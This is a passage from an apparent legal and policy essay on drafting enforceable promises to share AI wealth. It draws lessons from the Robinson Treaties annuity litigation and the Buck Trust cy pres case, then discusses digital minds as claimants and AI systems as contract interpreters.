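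For an AI promise, the controller could give an independent statistician the full method and raw data at signing, and update the data every year. The statistician could calculate the payment under both the old and new methods whenever the method changed. The contract would have to specify which result applied, or how quickly to move from one to the other. A gradual transition over several years would reduce what the controller could gain by timing the change.

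Drafters can also use worked examples to find disagreements before anyone signs, if they choose the right case. Argentina's 2005 prospectus included an example of the Adjustment Provision, but the judges found that it supported neither side. A useful example would have covered a year in which growth was 4.9% at the old prices and 2.9% at the new ones, and stated whether Argentina had to pay.

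## The Robinson Treaties: an annuity the payer could choose to raise

The Robinson Treaties of 1850 had no formula for the largest payments they allowed, whereas Argentina's creditors had a formula and fought over the figures used in it. The treaties let the Crown choose whether to make those payments, and it made none for almost 150 years.

Under the treaties, the Anishinaabe, an Indigenous people of the northern shores of Lake Huron and Lake Superior, ceded more than 100,000 square kilometres to the British Crown. They kept reserves and the right to hunt and fish, and were promised a yearly payment forever. The Crown (the government acting in the monarch's name, today both Canada and the province of Ontario) has paid each beneficiary $4 a year since 1875. Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of Canada in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule*, Jamal (2024) called those payments "a mockery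 of the Crown's treaty promise".

### The parts of the clause

The Huron and Superior Anishinaabe signed separate but nearly identical treaties. Each group received £2,000 at once. The annuity was £600 for the Huron and £500 for the Superior, or about $1.70 and $1.60 a person. An "augmentation clause" provided for increases in the annuity.

| Part | What the clause provides | What it leaves open |
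|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The land yields enough for the government to pay more "without incurring loss" | Which costs count |
| Base | What the ceded territory produces | Whether that includes taxes on companies working there |
| Required increase | Up to £1 a person, then about $4 | Very little |
| Discretion above $4 | "such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order" | Whether to pay more, and how much |
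| Timing | "from time to time" | Any date |
| Decrease | In proportion to numbers, if the population falls below two-thirds of its 1850 level | Very little |

The Crown can exceed the $4 cap if it chooses. The clause is much more exact about reducing the annuity than about raising it. It would have cut the payment by a set proportion if the population fell, but it did not oblige the Crown to pay any particular sum above $4, even after a rich discovery of nickel.

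### Why the negotiators left the sum open

Since 1818, the Crown had usually paid $10 a year for each person alive when a treaty was signed, whatever the land was worth. In 1849 a provincial commission visited the upper Great Lakes, where the Crown had been issuing mining licences without a treaty. It called the region a "vast but sterile territory" and recommended a lower annuity than usual, to be increased if anyone found new wealth there. No earlier treaty had tied an annuity to the future value of the land.

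The province was also short of money, and its negotiator, William Robinson, did not have enough to offer $10 a head. Chief Shingwaukonse, who led the Huron delegation, asked for $10 anyway, repeatedly over several days. Robinson refused each time and warned that those who did not sign would get nothing.

The augmentation clause let Robinson offer about a sixth of the usual annuity without asking the Anishinaabe to accept that their land was worthless. If the land proved to be worth as little as the Crown believed, the clause would cost the Crown nothing. Argentina's GDP-linked securities settled a similar disagreement about growth, but they specified the creditors' share of any gains, while Robinson's clause specified a share only up to $4.

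### One increase since 1850

Chiefs petitioned for years before the government raised the annuity to $4 in 1875. They also won arrears for the period since 1850, because the land could have supported the higher payment earlier. But the treaties named "the Government of this Province" as the payer, and the formation of Canada in 1867 had split that province into Ontario and Quebec. Canada, Ontario and Quebec disputed who owed the arrears, and the case went as far as the Privy Council in London. The beneficiaries began to receive the arrears in 1903.

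The Crown never raised the annuity again. Evidence at trial put the number of beneficiaries across the two treaties at 43,472 in 2017, so $4 each would come to about $174,000 a year. Meanwhile, Ontario collected revenue from the territory's mines, forests, hydroelectric dams and land sales. According to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), Chief Duncan Michano of Biigtigong Nishnaabeg testified that his community had no electricity or running water when he was a child, while a town a short walk away had running water and a power plant.

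The Crown paid the compulsory part of the annuity, some of it decades late, and none of the optional part. The models of delegation predict this behavior from a payer that wants to keep as much as it can.

### How the courts read the clause

The Superior Anishinaabe sued in 2001 and the Huron in 2014. The main disagreement was over payments above $4.

| Reading | Payments above $4 a person | Who supported it |
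|---|---|---|
| Unlimited choice | The Crown may refuse for any reason or none | Ontario, until it dropped the argument |
| Compulsory increases | The total must rise whenever the land can support it; the $4 limits only the part handed to individuals | The trial judge and three of five appeal judges |
| Reviewable choice | The Crown decides, and courts can review its decision | Two of five appeal judges and the Supreme Court |

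The trial judge, Justice Hennessy, ruled in 2018 that the treaties promised the Anishinaabe a "fair share" of the Crown's net revenue from the territory's resources. She left the size of that share for later. The plaintiffs argued for all of the net revenue or, failing that, two-thirds of it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal for Ontario unanimously rejected the "fair share" interpretation, but a majority agreed that increases to the annuity were compulsory.

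The Supreme Court accepted that the treaties involved some sharing of future revenue, but not a fair share, and it found that increases above $4 were not compulsory. Jamal thought that dividing the annuity into an unlimited collective part and a capped individual part strained the text. No treaty since 1818 had done so, and a province in financial crisis was unlikely to have accepted an unlimited obligation.

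Canadian courts resolve ambiguities in old treaties in favour of the Indigenous signatories, but only if an ambiguity remains after studying the text and its history. Here the court found that the history settled the question, so the rule did not help the Anishinaabe. A clause in an AI agreement that resolved doubts in the beneficiaries' favour could fail in the same way if the interpreter found no real doubt.

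### Why the Crown's choice had limits

Ontario had dropped its claim to unlimited discretion by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, but Jamal explained why the claim would have failed. Canadian law gives no public official absolute discretion, so a treaty could not have granted it. The Crown must also act honourably towards Indigenous peoples, a constitutional principle known as the honour of the Crown.

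Evidence about what the Anishinaabe understood in 1850 supported the same conclusion. Elder Rita Corbiere, who translated the treaties for the trial, could find no exact equivalent for "graciously pleased". She translated it as a promise of more if the Queen "has a good heart and has a mind to do so", and explained that the Anishinaabe expected leaders to be generous. The court concluded that the Anishinaabe had understood that the Crown had a choice but no right to ignore their needs.

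Following this reasoning, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment on Appeal* (2024) declared that the Crown must consider from time to time whether it can raise the annuity without loss. If it can, it must decide "diligently, honourably, liberally, and justly" whether to do so and by how much, and courts can review the decision. The court also declared that the Crown had dishonourably breached the treaties.

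### Why the court did not set the sum itself

After rejecting unlimited discretion, the court could have calculated the debt, but Jamal gave several reasons not to do so at that stage. The treaties promised that the Crown would consider an increase and decide, not that it would pay a particular amount. An amount set by a judge would have replaced both the Crown's decision and the negotiation that the Anishinaabe regarded as part of the relationship. The Crown also had to weigh their claim against the needs of everyone else in Ontario and Canada, which governments are better equipped to do than courts.

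But a declaration alone would have left the Anishinaabe relying on a payer that had ignored them since 1875, so the court ordered the Crown to negotiate with the Superior plaintiffs over past payments. If the talks failed, the Crown had to name a sum and justify it within six months of the judgment. A court could then review the negotiations and the sum, and if either was dishonourable, it could send the decision back or set the amount itself. The Crown could not choose zero, because everyone accepted that it could have afforded more than $4.

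This solution had a drawback for the Superior plaintiffs. Justice Hennessy had already heard months of economic evidence on compensation and expected to rule within about six months of September 2023. The Supreme Court suspended that part of the case, so the payer named a figure before any judge did.

The argument for deferring to the Crown would be much weaker if applied to an AI company. A government has to balance the needs of its whole population, whereas a company's directors mostly answer to shareholders. If a company had promised "such further sum as the board may approve", a court would have less reason to let the board make the first decision after a long breach.

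### A settlement for the Huron and a decision for the Superior

The Huron plaintiffs settled before the Supreme Court ruled. They began negotiating in April 2022, while the Court of Appeal's ruling that increases were compulsory still stood. In June 2023 they announced a $10 billion settlement for past claims, with Canada and Ontario each paying half. It became final in February 2024 and did not depend on the outcome of the appeal.

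The Superior plaintiffs had claimed $126.3 billion at trial. In the talks the Supreme Court ordered, Canada and Ontario together offered $3 billion in December 2024, and the plaintiffs countered with $35.7 billion. On 27 January 2025 the Crown set the amount at $3.6 billion, about $221,000 for each of an estimated 16,259 people. The two governments each published reasons, reaching the same total by very different calculations.

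| Step | Canada | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Net revenue from the land since 1850, with interest | $11.15 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Share for the Anishinaabe | 27% | 100% |
| Subtotal | About $3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Additions | $0.6 billion, half from each government, mainly for needs and the severity of the breach | $0.675 billion for taxes and $0.225 billion for generosity |
| Total | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |

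Ontario's share of 100% applied to a much smaller estimate of revenue than Canada's 27% did. At trial, Ontario's experts had estimated that revenue at minus $4.2 billion. Ontario raised its estimate by $6.9 billion after the plaintiffs challenged the expenses its experts had included. The words "without incurring loss" therefore gave the payer a second way to resist, because a broad enough list of expenses can make profitable land appear to lose money.

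Both governments compared their total with the Huron settlement. The Superior population was about 37% of the Huron population, and the Superior plaintiffs received 36% as much money. Justice Hennessy called this "an implausible coincidence" unless equal payments per head had been the ceiling from the start. She also criticised the governments because they refused for months to say whether the Huron settlement mattered to them and sent negotiators with too little authority to make concessions.

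She nevertheless left the $3.6 billion in place in February 2026 because she found it within the range of honourable results. That range appears to have been wide. Ontario considered the Superior territory a quarter as productive as the Huron territory, so a comparison based on the land's output would have given $2.5 billion. The plaintiffs calculated that matching the Huron settlement according to need would take at least $6.06 billion. A court that reviews whether the payer's figure is defensible, rather than whether it is the best one, might have accepted either.

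The money has not reached everyone. Six of the 12 First Nations involved maintain that they never gave up title to their land. One of them, Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the six signatory nations have received their shares, while its own 7.38%, about $266 million, is earning interest until it settles its title claim.

The courts have not set a new annuity. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on the case says Canada is still paying $4 while it works with Ontario and the First Nations on a process for updating the amount. The Supreme Court ruled that the Crown must reconsider the annuity as often as its honour requires, but did not specify how often that is.

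### What the payer gains by waiting

The Crown escaped most of the cost of the treaties without repudiating them. It kept paying $4 and put off deciding whether to pay more. Delay is a form of reneging that is hard to challenge when a promise has no deadline, because the payer can always say it has not decided yet.

Interest is supposed to remove the advantage of paying late, but over such a long period the result depends heavily on the rate. The plaintiffs' estimate of net revenue was about $11.2 billion with interest at 5.3%, the rate on trust accounts that the government holds for First Nations, and $56.9 billion at 7.2%, the return on a mixed portfolio of investments. A dollar from 1900 would have grown to about $600 by 2024 at a constant 5.3%, and to about $5,500 at 7.2%.

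Ontario used 4.9%, based on the yield of long-term government bonds. At that rate the Crown pays roughly what it would have paid to borrow the money, so it loses little by paying late. An AI company that could earn 20% a year on new data centres would gain a great deal by paying late at 5%. Drafters can prevent this by setting in advance an interest rate on late payments that is at least as high as the payer's own return.

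Waiting also made the debt harder to measure. Ontario's public accounts did not separate the treaty territory from the rest of the province, so economists had to estimate the territory's share of revenue and expenses for each year since 1850. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice suggested that this might be because Ontario had not acknowledged any duty to measure or share the wealth until very recently.

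The sources of revenue also changed. Mining, forestry, land and water provided 30% of Ontario's revenue in 1913 but less than 1% in 2020, partly because the economy diversified and partly because the government began to tax incomes. Ontario now collected some of the wealth from the land through general taxes, which nobody could trace reliably to the territory. Canada also received about $57 million from radio-frequency licences, and the parties disagreed about whether the land had "produced" that money. No negotiator in 1850 could have anticipated that question. Annual accounts from the start would have exposed these disagreements while the sums were small and the records recent.

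No interest rate can compensate beneficiaries who have died. The plaintiffs' experts estimated the gap between the beneficiaries' incomes and those of other Canadians at $153 billion or more. Ontario objected that most of this gap arose before 1950 and reflected the incomes of people who had died. Some of the First Nations replied that this ignored the generations who had given up the land and received almost nothing for it.

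### What the open wording preserved

Despite its faults, the augmentation clause was eventually worth far more than the fixed annuity Shingwaukonse requested. At the usual $10 for each person alive at signing, the Superior Anishinaabe would have received $12,400 a year. Divided among the 2024 population, that is about 76 cents each. People in 1850 would have been much better off with $10, but their descendants would have had no clause to support a claim for billions.

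Other First Nations are now challenging fixed annuities. In July 2026 the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation sued over the $5 a year that its members receive under an 1899 treaty (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*). Its chief, Allan Adam, said that his ancestors had expected the benefits to keep their value. That expectation seems harder to prove than a written promise of increases. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* on annuity indexation mentions a similar case about another treaty, whose trial ended in February 2026.

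Flexible wording therefore preserved the claim, but to turn it into money the beneficiaries needed an independent court, a government that would obey it, and a legal principle strong enough to limit the Crown's choice. That principle, the honour of the Crown, draws its constitutional force from a provision adopted in 1982. Ontario's time limits on lawsuits could have ended the case, as a time limit ended Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, but the Supreme Court held that they did not cover treaty claims.

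The beneficiaries had to survive as organised communities, with leaders who could sue on their behalf and keep a case going for decades. "The public" has no chiefs or councils to sue over an AI company's promise. Litigation on this scale is also expensive. The Huron legal team had returned $255 million, which the Robinson Huron Treaty Litigation Fund was holding while the lawyers appealed a judge's decision that could affect what happened to the money.

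Before 2024, even a perfect enforcer could have collected no more than $4 a person. The treaties would also have needed a date for each decision, published accounts of what the land produced, and an automatic increase whenever the Crown missed the date. With those terms and a minimum payment that rose over time, the beneficiaries would have gained when the Crown failed to act. A court, or an AI system in its place, would then have had to review only the decisions the Crown made.

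## The Buck Trust and the choice of beneficiaries before a windfall

The Robinson Treaties gave their beneficiaries far less than the land could support, and Beryl Buck's will created the opposite problem. She left oil shares to charity in Marin County, California, one of the richest counties in the United States, and the shares soon multiplied in value. The trustee asked a court to let it spend some of the money in neighbouring counties, and in 1986 the court refused.

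Buck died on 30 May 1975. Her will required the trustee to spend the money within the county on "care for the needy" or on any other charitable, educational or religious cause. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) takes its facts largely from the court's decision. Buck owned 69,156 shares in the Belridge Oil Company, which the tax authorities accepted as worth about $170 each, or $11.7 million. In 1979 Shell bought the shares for $3,665 each, and the gift became worth $253 million, almost 22 times as much. By 1987 it had reached about $450 million.

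The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served Marin and four other Bay Area counties. In 1982–83 it granted $25.5 million in Marin and $10 million in the other four combined, according to the California Supreme Court's ruling in *San Francisco Foundation v. Superior Court* (1984). The foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* puts Marin's share of the area's population at 7%, so the county received roughly 34 times as much per resident as the other four. One grant gave $20,000 to a homeowners' association with a members-only pool to hire a swimming coach.

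The foundation could change the terms by petitioning the court or by using the "variance power" in its governing documents, which let its distribution committee alter the purpose of a gift, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members voted to use this power, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation then petitioned the court to let it spend part of the income in the other four counties after a three-year transition.

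The trial began in February 1986. In July the foundation withdrew its petition and asked to resign as trustee, but 46 objectors continued to pursue the petition, so Judge Homer Thompson still had to rule on it. He rejected it on 15 August, and nobody appealed. The trust paid the lawyers' fees, which came to more than $12 million.

### Why inefficiency was not enough

The foundation relied on cy pres, a doctrine whose name comes from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Ryan (2023), in *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine*, describes it as placing courts in the shoes of the donor. Under the common formulation that Dale quotes, a court may redirect a charitable gift on two conditions:

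- The donor's particular purpose is, or has become, impossible, impracticable or illegal to carry out.
- The donor also had a more general intention to give to charity.

The court then picks another charitable purpose that falls within the general intention.

Buck's gift clearly met the second condition, because her will dedicated the money to charity irrevocably. Nobody seriously argued that spending it in Marin was illegal or impossible, so the remaining question was whether it was "impracticable". The foundation argued that so large a sum did much less good in Marin than it would in neighboring counties. Judge Thompson held that inefficiency did not make spending the money in Marin impracticable. Early in the trial, he had excluded evidence about needs in the other counties.

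The wording of the will helped the foundation's opponents. It covered charitable, religious and educational purposes as well as care for the needy, and Marin was unlikely to run out of such purposes even if it ran short of needy residents. In 1983 a consultant told the foundation that no level of giving was likely to eliminate a community's legitimate needs. That same year, the foundation's own director wrote that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the income available.

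A strict test also protects other gifts. Almost any donation could do more good elsewhere, so a court that redirected inefficient gifts could redirect nearly all of them. *Restricted Charitable Gifts*, an article in the Albany Law Review, notes that a charity may not be free to switch to purposes it considers more efficient or more useful to the public.

American law has since become a little more flexible. The Maine Legislature's *§413. Cy pres*, which follows a model law that many states have adopted, adds "wasteful" to the traditional grounds for changing a trust's purpose. According to legal commentary on a similar rule, the money must far exceed what the purpose needs, and having a better use for it is not enough. The Buck petition might have failed that test too, since the causes Buck's will allowed could absorb almost any sum.

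### Buck's words and her likely wishes

Each side claimed to be defending what Buck wanted. All five wills she made between 1961 and 1973 limited the money to Marin. She and her husband thought the shares were worth much more than their market price and told their lawyer not to sell. The judge found that she meant the money for Marin "irrespective of its value".

John Simon, a Yale professor whom Dale quotes, pointed out that most foundations cover a wider area when they have more to spend. By that standard, limiting the gift to Marin suited the sum Buck thought she was leaving, but not the larger sum she actually left. Simon called the increase a "posthumous surprise" and asked whether she would have wanted to share it with Marin's neighbours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*, the foundation argued that she would never have limited so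 large a sum to an affluent county.

The evidence about her wishes fits either view. She thought that shares trading at around $100 were worth much more, but she may have had $300 in mind rather than $3,665. The foundation's reading of her intentions was not neutral, however, because it wanted to move the money to other counties it served. It also already knew about the higher value when it accepted the trust.

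Asking what the donor would have wanted is more dangerous when the payer is alive and still holds the money. Buck's estate had already handed over the shares, and cy pres could only have moved them from one charitable use to another. An AI company that still held its money could argue that it would never have promised 10% of its profits if it had known how large they would be, and it might be right. Drafters could let an interpreter ask what the parties would have chosen with full knowledge, but the answer should change only who receives the money, not how much the controller pays.

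A donor can also settle the question in advance. Dale suggests that Buck's will could have included a sentence applying the Marin limit whatever her estate was worth. Buck could just as easily have left the first $2 million of annual income to Marin and the rest to all five counties. Her will had a fallback clause, which a lawyer had added for tax reasons, but it applied only if her purposes "cannot, at any time, be accomplished".

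The settlement reserved 20% to 25% of the money for up to three major projects that would operate from Marin for the benefit of "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. The will allowed this because, as Dale notes, it restricted where the trustee spent the money, not who benefited. Similarly, a free medical service run from the United States and open to anyone in the world would be allowed under a promise to spend AI wealth "in the United States", but not under a promise to spend it "on Americans".

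The new trustee has since granted more than $1 billion from the trust in Marin, according to the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*. The San Francisco Foundation now tries to avoid similar disputes by selling donated shares immediately. If Buck's executors had sold her shares at their 1975 tax value, there would have been no dispute, but charity would have received about $240 million less.

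### One country or the whole world

A promise to share AI wealth could create a far larger mismatch. Suppose it eventually pays out $80 trillion a year. Each person would receive about $235,000 if the promise covers only the 340 million people in the United States, whose residents Sanders's bill would pay, but $10,000 if it covers all 8 billion people in the world. With a payout of only $350 billion, each American would receive about $1,030 under the national promise, while each person would receive $44 under the worldwide one, before the cost of delivering it.

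The best choice of beneficiaries may therefore depend on the size of the payout, which nobody knows at signing. Drafters can write a rule that allows for this, such as giving the first $1 trillion a year to residents of the country that hosts the companies, and everything above that to everyone in the world, including those residents. A payout of $350 billion would then stay in the host country. With a payout of $80 trillion, each American would receive about $12,800 and everyone else about $9,900. As in the Windfall Clause, the threshold would need to be a fraction of world output.

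Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that states usually give more to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and just as worthy of help. One possible justification is that people owe more to members of their own community. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument might also favour some AI systems, since one that worked as someone's assistant or administrator could have closer social ties to that person than a stranger on another continent. If such systems came to count morally, a promise that excluded foreigners for lack of social ties might have to include domestic AI systems before foreigners.

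### People born after the signing

New claimants can't dilute a promise made to everyone alive at signing, but the number of claimants shrinks as people die. If half of the original 8 billion had died before an $80 trillion payout, the survivors would receive $20,000 each and everyone born since the signing would receive nothing. If only a million survived, they would receive $80 million each. Letting people inherit shares would prevent this concentration, but it would favour families with few children.

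Some philosophers hold that morality concerns making existing people happy and gives us no reason to create more happy people. Shulman and Bostrom explain that a strict version of this view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which most people find hard to accept. They also note that the difficulty disappears once the new beings exist. If companies signed a promise in 2026 and began paying in 2060, someone born in 2040 would by then be a 20-year-old with ordinary needs, and her being born after the signing seems a poor reason to exclude her.

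Paying everyone alive on the payment date solves this problem, and it works well while the population changes slowly. If the population grew from 8 billion to 10 billion, a $10,000 payment would fall to $8,000.

### Claimants that can multiply

An open class becomes much less stable if it includes digital minds, meaning software whose interests matter morally, such as conscious AI systems or detailed simulations of human brains. Such minds may never exist in large numbers. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, says it is reasonable to be highly uncertain whether designs that produce consciousness will have commercial value. But it adds that if companies have reasons to build digital minds, their numbers could grow very rapidly, because software is easy to copy.

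Suppose 72 billion copied minds qualify for the $80 trillion payout alongside 8 billion humans. Each of the 80 billion claimants receives $1,000, and humanity's total falls from $80 trillion to $8 trillion, although nobody has broken or amended the promise. If the number of copies then doubled every month, each payment would be about $35 after five months.

Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a universal basic income. Equal payments could fall below what a human needs to live and approach the much lower cost of running a digital mind. Sending the money wherever it did the most good would not protect humans either. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. An interpreter that tried to support as many months of life as possible would favour the digital minds by 120 to 1.

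*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises that paper for confusing the idea that a single digital mind might have a stronger claim than a single human with the idea that a vast number of digital minds might have a stronger claim together. The distinction matters for drafting because a clause that gives every claimant an equal share prevents any individual from claiming more, but doesn't limit what a vast number of digital minds could claim together.

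Copying could also let the controller renege. If an AI company created the 72 billion minds itself and charged each one $1,000 a year for computing power, it would recover $72 trillion of the $80 trillion it had paid. Humans would lose nine-tenths of the money even if an enforcer ensured that the company made every payment on time.

Shulman and Bostrom look for acceptable limits by imagining that humans could produce a baby every few minutes. They expect societies would then require parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs, or would ration permits to have children. If people could duplicate themselves, each person might have to share a single vote with their copies.

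A promise to share AI wealth could limit payments in a similar way. A person who made nine copies of themselves would split one $10,000 payment with them, leaving $1,000 each and everyone else's payment unchanged. Minds created by a company would have no payment to split, so the company would have to support them. At 4% interest, it would need to post a $25,000 bond to give one mind $1,000 a year.

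### Closed lists, open classes and group shares

The table shows how three designs would divide $80 trillion if there were 8 billion humans and 72 billion digital minds.

| Design | Example | Payment per eligible human | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Everyone alive at signing | $10,000, or more once some have died | Excludes later generations and new kinds of claimant |
| Open class | Every being that counts morally | $1,000 | New claimants, or whoever creates them, can dilute everyone else's payment |
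| Fixed group shares | Half to humans, half to digital minds | $5,000 | The shares may not suit the groups' eventual sizes |

As a compromise, Shulman and Bostrom suggest a more lopsided split between the groups, with 99.99% of resources going to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who cared only about total welfare would find this almost as good as giving digital minds everything. Humans could still do extremely well, because digital minds might make the economy many orders of magnitude larger.

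The benefit to humans depends entirely on that growth. If the payout were still $80 trillion, 0.01% of it would be $8 billion, or $1 per person. To give 8 billion people $10,000 each, the payout would have to reach $800 quadrillion a year, which is 8,000 times a world economy of $100 trillion. Drafters who fix a tiny percentage in advance are betting on an enormous economy, so they should add a minimum payment per person.

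Fixed shares can also produce extreme payments when one group is very small. If half the payout belonged to digital minds and only 1,000 of them qualified, each would receive $40 billion a year. A combined rule could avoid this by paying every claimant equally while guaranteeing humans at least half the total. With 1,000 digital minds, everyone would receive almost exactly $10,000. With 8 billion, everyone would receive $5,000. With 72 billion, humans would still receive $5,000 each, while digital minds would receive about $556.

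Guaranteeing humans half is arbitrary and may be unjust. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They still think protecting humans could be defensible as a practical compromise, much as societies protect minorities whose needs are expensive to meet.

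Simulated human brains would be especially hard to classify. If they counted as human, copying them could dilute the human half, so the rule that copies must share one payment would have to apply there too.

Somebody also needs the power to admit claimants whom the drafters left out. The San Francisco Foundation had such a power, but Buck's lawyer testified that he had not known about it and would not have recommended the foundation if he had. An AI promise should state the power openly and give it to people who gain nothing from using it. The foundation required unanimity, which let a minority block a change that a simple majority would have allowed. The guaranteed half would make a lower voting threshold less risky, because even mistakenly admitting billions of digital minds could not reduce a human's $10,000 payment below $5,000.

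## AI systems as interpreters of old promises

An AI system could decide the cases that drafters leave open, such as whether a digital mind may claim a payment or whether a spun-off affiliate still owes one. Supporters hope that drafters would then no longer have to choose between rigid rules and discretion that a controller can abuse.

The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett made an early version of this argument in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017). They predicted that lawmakers would set a broad goal, such as safe driving, and machines would turn it into a specific instruction for each situation. A device would show drivers the speed limit for the current road and weather, so they would no longer have to guess what a "reasonable speed" was. In *Self-Driving Contracts* (2017), they applied the idea to private agreements. The parties would choose the objectives, and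 software would fill in the terms as circumstances changed.

If a company had promised "a fair share of AI wealth", AI software might calculate the amount due each quarter. This would remove a major drawback of standards in Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards, since the company would know what it owed before it had to pay. But the software would still need a goal it could calculate from. It would have no equivalent of the crash numbers engineers can use to check a speed limit, because no later event would show that a payment had been fair.

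In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the goals that people give AI systems to incomplete contracts. A worker told to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if nobody mentioned it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. Contracts between people work despite their gaps because courts and shared norms supply the missing terms, and AI systems would need to learn to use those norms. The parties to a promise that lasts decades would also have to choose whether an AI system should interpret it by the norms of the year they signed or those of the year of payment.

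### Consulting drafters who are no longer there

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote in 2022, describes how an AI system could preserve the drafters' intentions. Writing records only a small part of what its authors thought, so nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about a new technology. An advanced AI system could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. Their successors could store copies of that system in many places and run one whenever an unforeseen case arose.

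If a company promised to share AI wealth, an AI system might interview its directors and the beneficiaries' representatives about how the promise should apply to mergers, affiliates and companies without staff. Decades later, the system would answer questions about the promise on their behalf.

The paper argues that such institutions would be feasible, not that anyone is likely to build them, and it assumes that developers learn to make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. It also identifies a problem with learning. To judge a changed world, the stored system must first find out about it, and what it learns might alter its values. The paper suggests several checks:

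- The institution starts several fresh copies and tells each one the facts in a different order. If the order changes the answer, something irrelevant is affecting the judgment.
- A copy that knows little about the new world reads a summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning. If it is confident that the reasoning breaks a rule the original system never wanted broken, the better-informed copy may have drifted.
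- Many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote, which removes random errors.

If the copies still disagree, a cautious institution can choose an imperfect option that avoids disaster. In a sharing agreement, that could be the floor.

These checks protect a single stored intention, but the two sides of a promise may understand it differently. The company may have taken "profits" to mean the figure its auditors approve, while the public took it to mean whatever the owners gain. If the interviews took place after signing, each side would have a reason to answer in its own favour. Both sides should therefore approve the recorded answers before they sign, and publish them with the contract. Even then, many questions would concern things neither side had thought about.

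### Ten percent of a profit that no longer exists

Suppose a company promises in 2027 to pay the public "10% of the company's profits" every year. By 2050 a network of several hundred AI-run entities has taken over its models and data centres. The network reports no profit, because it mostly allocates computing power among its members instead of selling services. The heirs of the original shareholders still direct it. In 2050 it has 100 units of computing power to allocate:

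- 40 units keep the network running. This includes replacing worn-out chips and trading with outsiders for electricity.
- 35 units go towards building new data centres.
- 25 units go to projects that the heirs choose for themselves.

On a literal reading, the public gets nothing, because 10% of zero is zero. The interpreter might add that "the company" no longer exists.

If the interpreter follows the drafters' purpose, it must find the closest equivalent to profit. In 2027 the word meant what remained for the owners after the costs of running the business. Here those costs are 40 units, which leaves 60. The 35 units for new data centres count as profit, because accountants in 2027 did not deduct the whole cost of a new building at once, and the 40 units already cover wear. The public is therefore owed 6 units. The controller could reply that the drafters meant to share only what the owners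 took for themselves, which would reduce the payment to 2.5 units. The larger figure seems better supported, since the drafters wrote "profits" and not "dividends".

An interpreter that decides based on what is fair in 2050 can ignore the 10%. It might award 15 units if that were what a decent life for everyone required, nearly all 60 if it treated everyone alive as having an equal claim to the surplus, or nothing if people already lived comfortably on other income.

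| Reading | What the interpreter asks | Units owed |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | What profit did the company report? | 0 |
| Purpose, narrow version | What did the owners take for themselves? | 2.5 |
| Purpose, broad version | What was left after running costs? | 6 |
| Present fairness, based on need | What do people lack? | 15, or 0 if they lack nothing |
| Present fairness, based on equal claims | How would equals divide the surplus? | Nearly 60 |

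An honest and highly capable interpreter could defend any of these answers, so the parties still have to choose between rules and discretion when they tell it how to read the contract. A sensible compromise would fix the 10% and let the interpreter reinterpret only the words "company" and "profits" to fit their original purpose. The dispute would then be between 2.5 units and 6, instead of over anything from 0 to 60. The interpreter could also convert the payment into money, using the rate at which the network trades computing power for electricity.

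### Can language models recover a missing term?

Courts have begun to experiment with AI. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Arbel and Hoffman proposed that judges use language models to estimate what the words of a contract mean and to fill its gaps. According to a review in Jotwell, one question they had in mind was whether an insurance exclusion for a "flood" covers floods that people cause. Critics objected that nobody could check a model's answer because nobody knew the correct one.

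In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) avoided this objection by removing one agreed clause from each of three real contracts. For each contract, they described a dispute that the missing clause would have settled and asked people and models to choose among four outcomes. In one dispute, a musician cancels a concert after a fall and the booking agency still wants its commission. The missing clause gave the agency its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.

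Six leading models from early 2026 were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for the 48 lawyers and judges, 55% for the 465 members of the public, and 25% for guessing. The models scored 87% on a further 119 commercial contracts. Two of the models had finished training before the parties filed 112 of those contracts, so these two could not have memorised them, and they scored no lower on those 112.

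The models did best on standard documents. They were correct on 98% of promissory notes but only 61% of indemnification provisions, which determine who covers whose losses. They were correct 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed normal practice and 60% of the time when it reversed it. An AI model classified the clauses as normal or unusual, so the exact gap is uncertain. But in the three original disputes, the models still scored 68% when they saw only the contract's title, which suggests that much of their success came from prior knowledge of what such contracts usually contain.

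A promise to share the wealth of a transformed economy has no standard terms, so the 60% is probably a better guide than the 88%, and even 60% may be too optimistic. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that their test provides little evidence about points on which the parties disagreed or would have disagreed. In the computing network example, there is no hidden clause to recover, because the drafters in 2027 never decided how to treat a business without profits.

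Arbel and Hoffman would keep judges and treat a model's answer as evidence that each side can challenge and that a judge must weigh and explain.

### Following the words or the purpose

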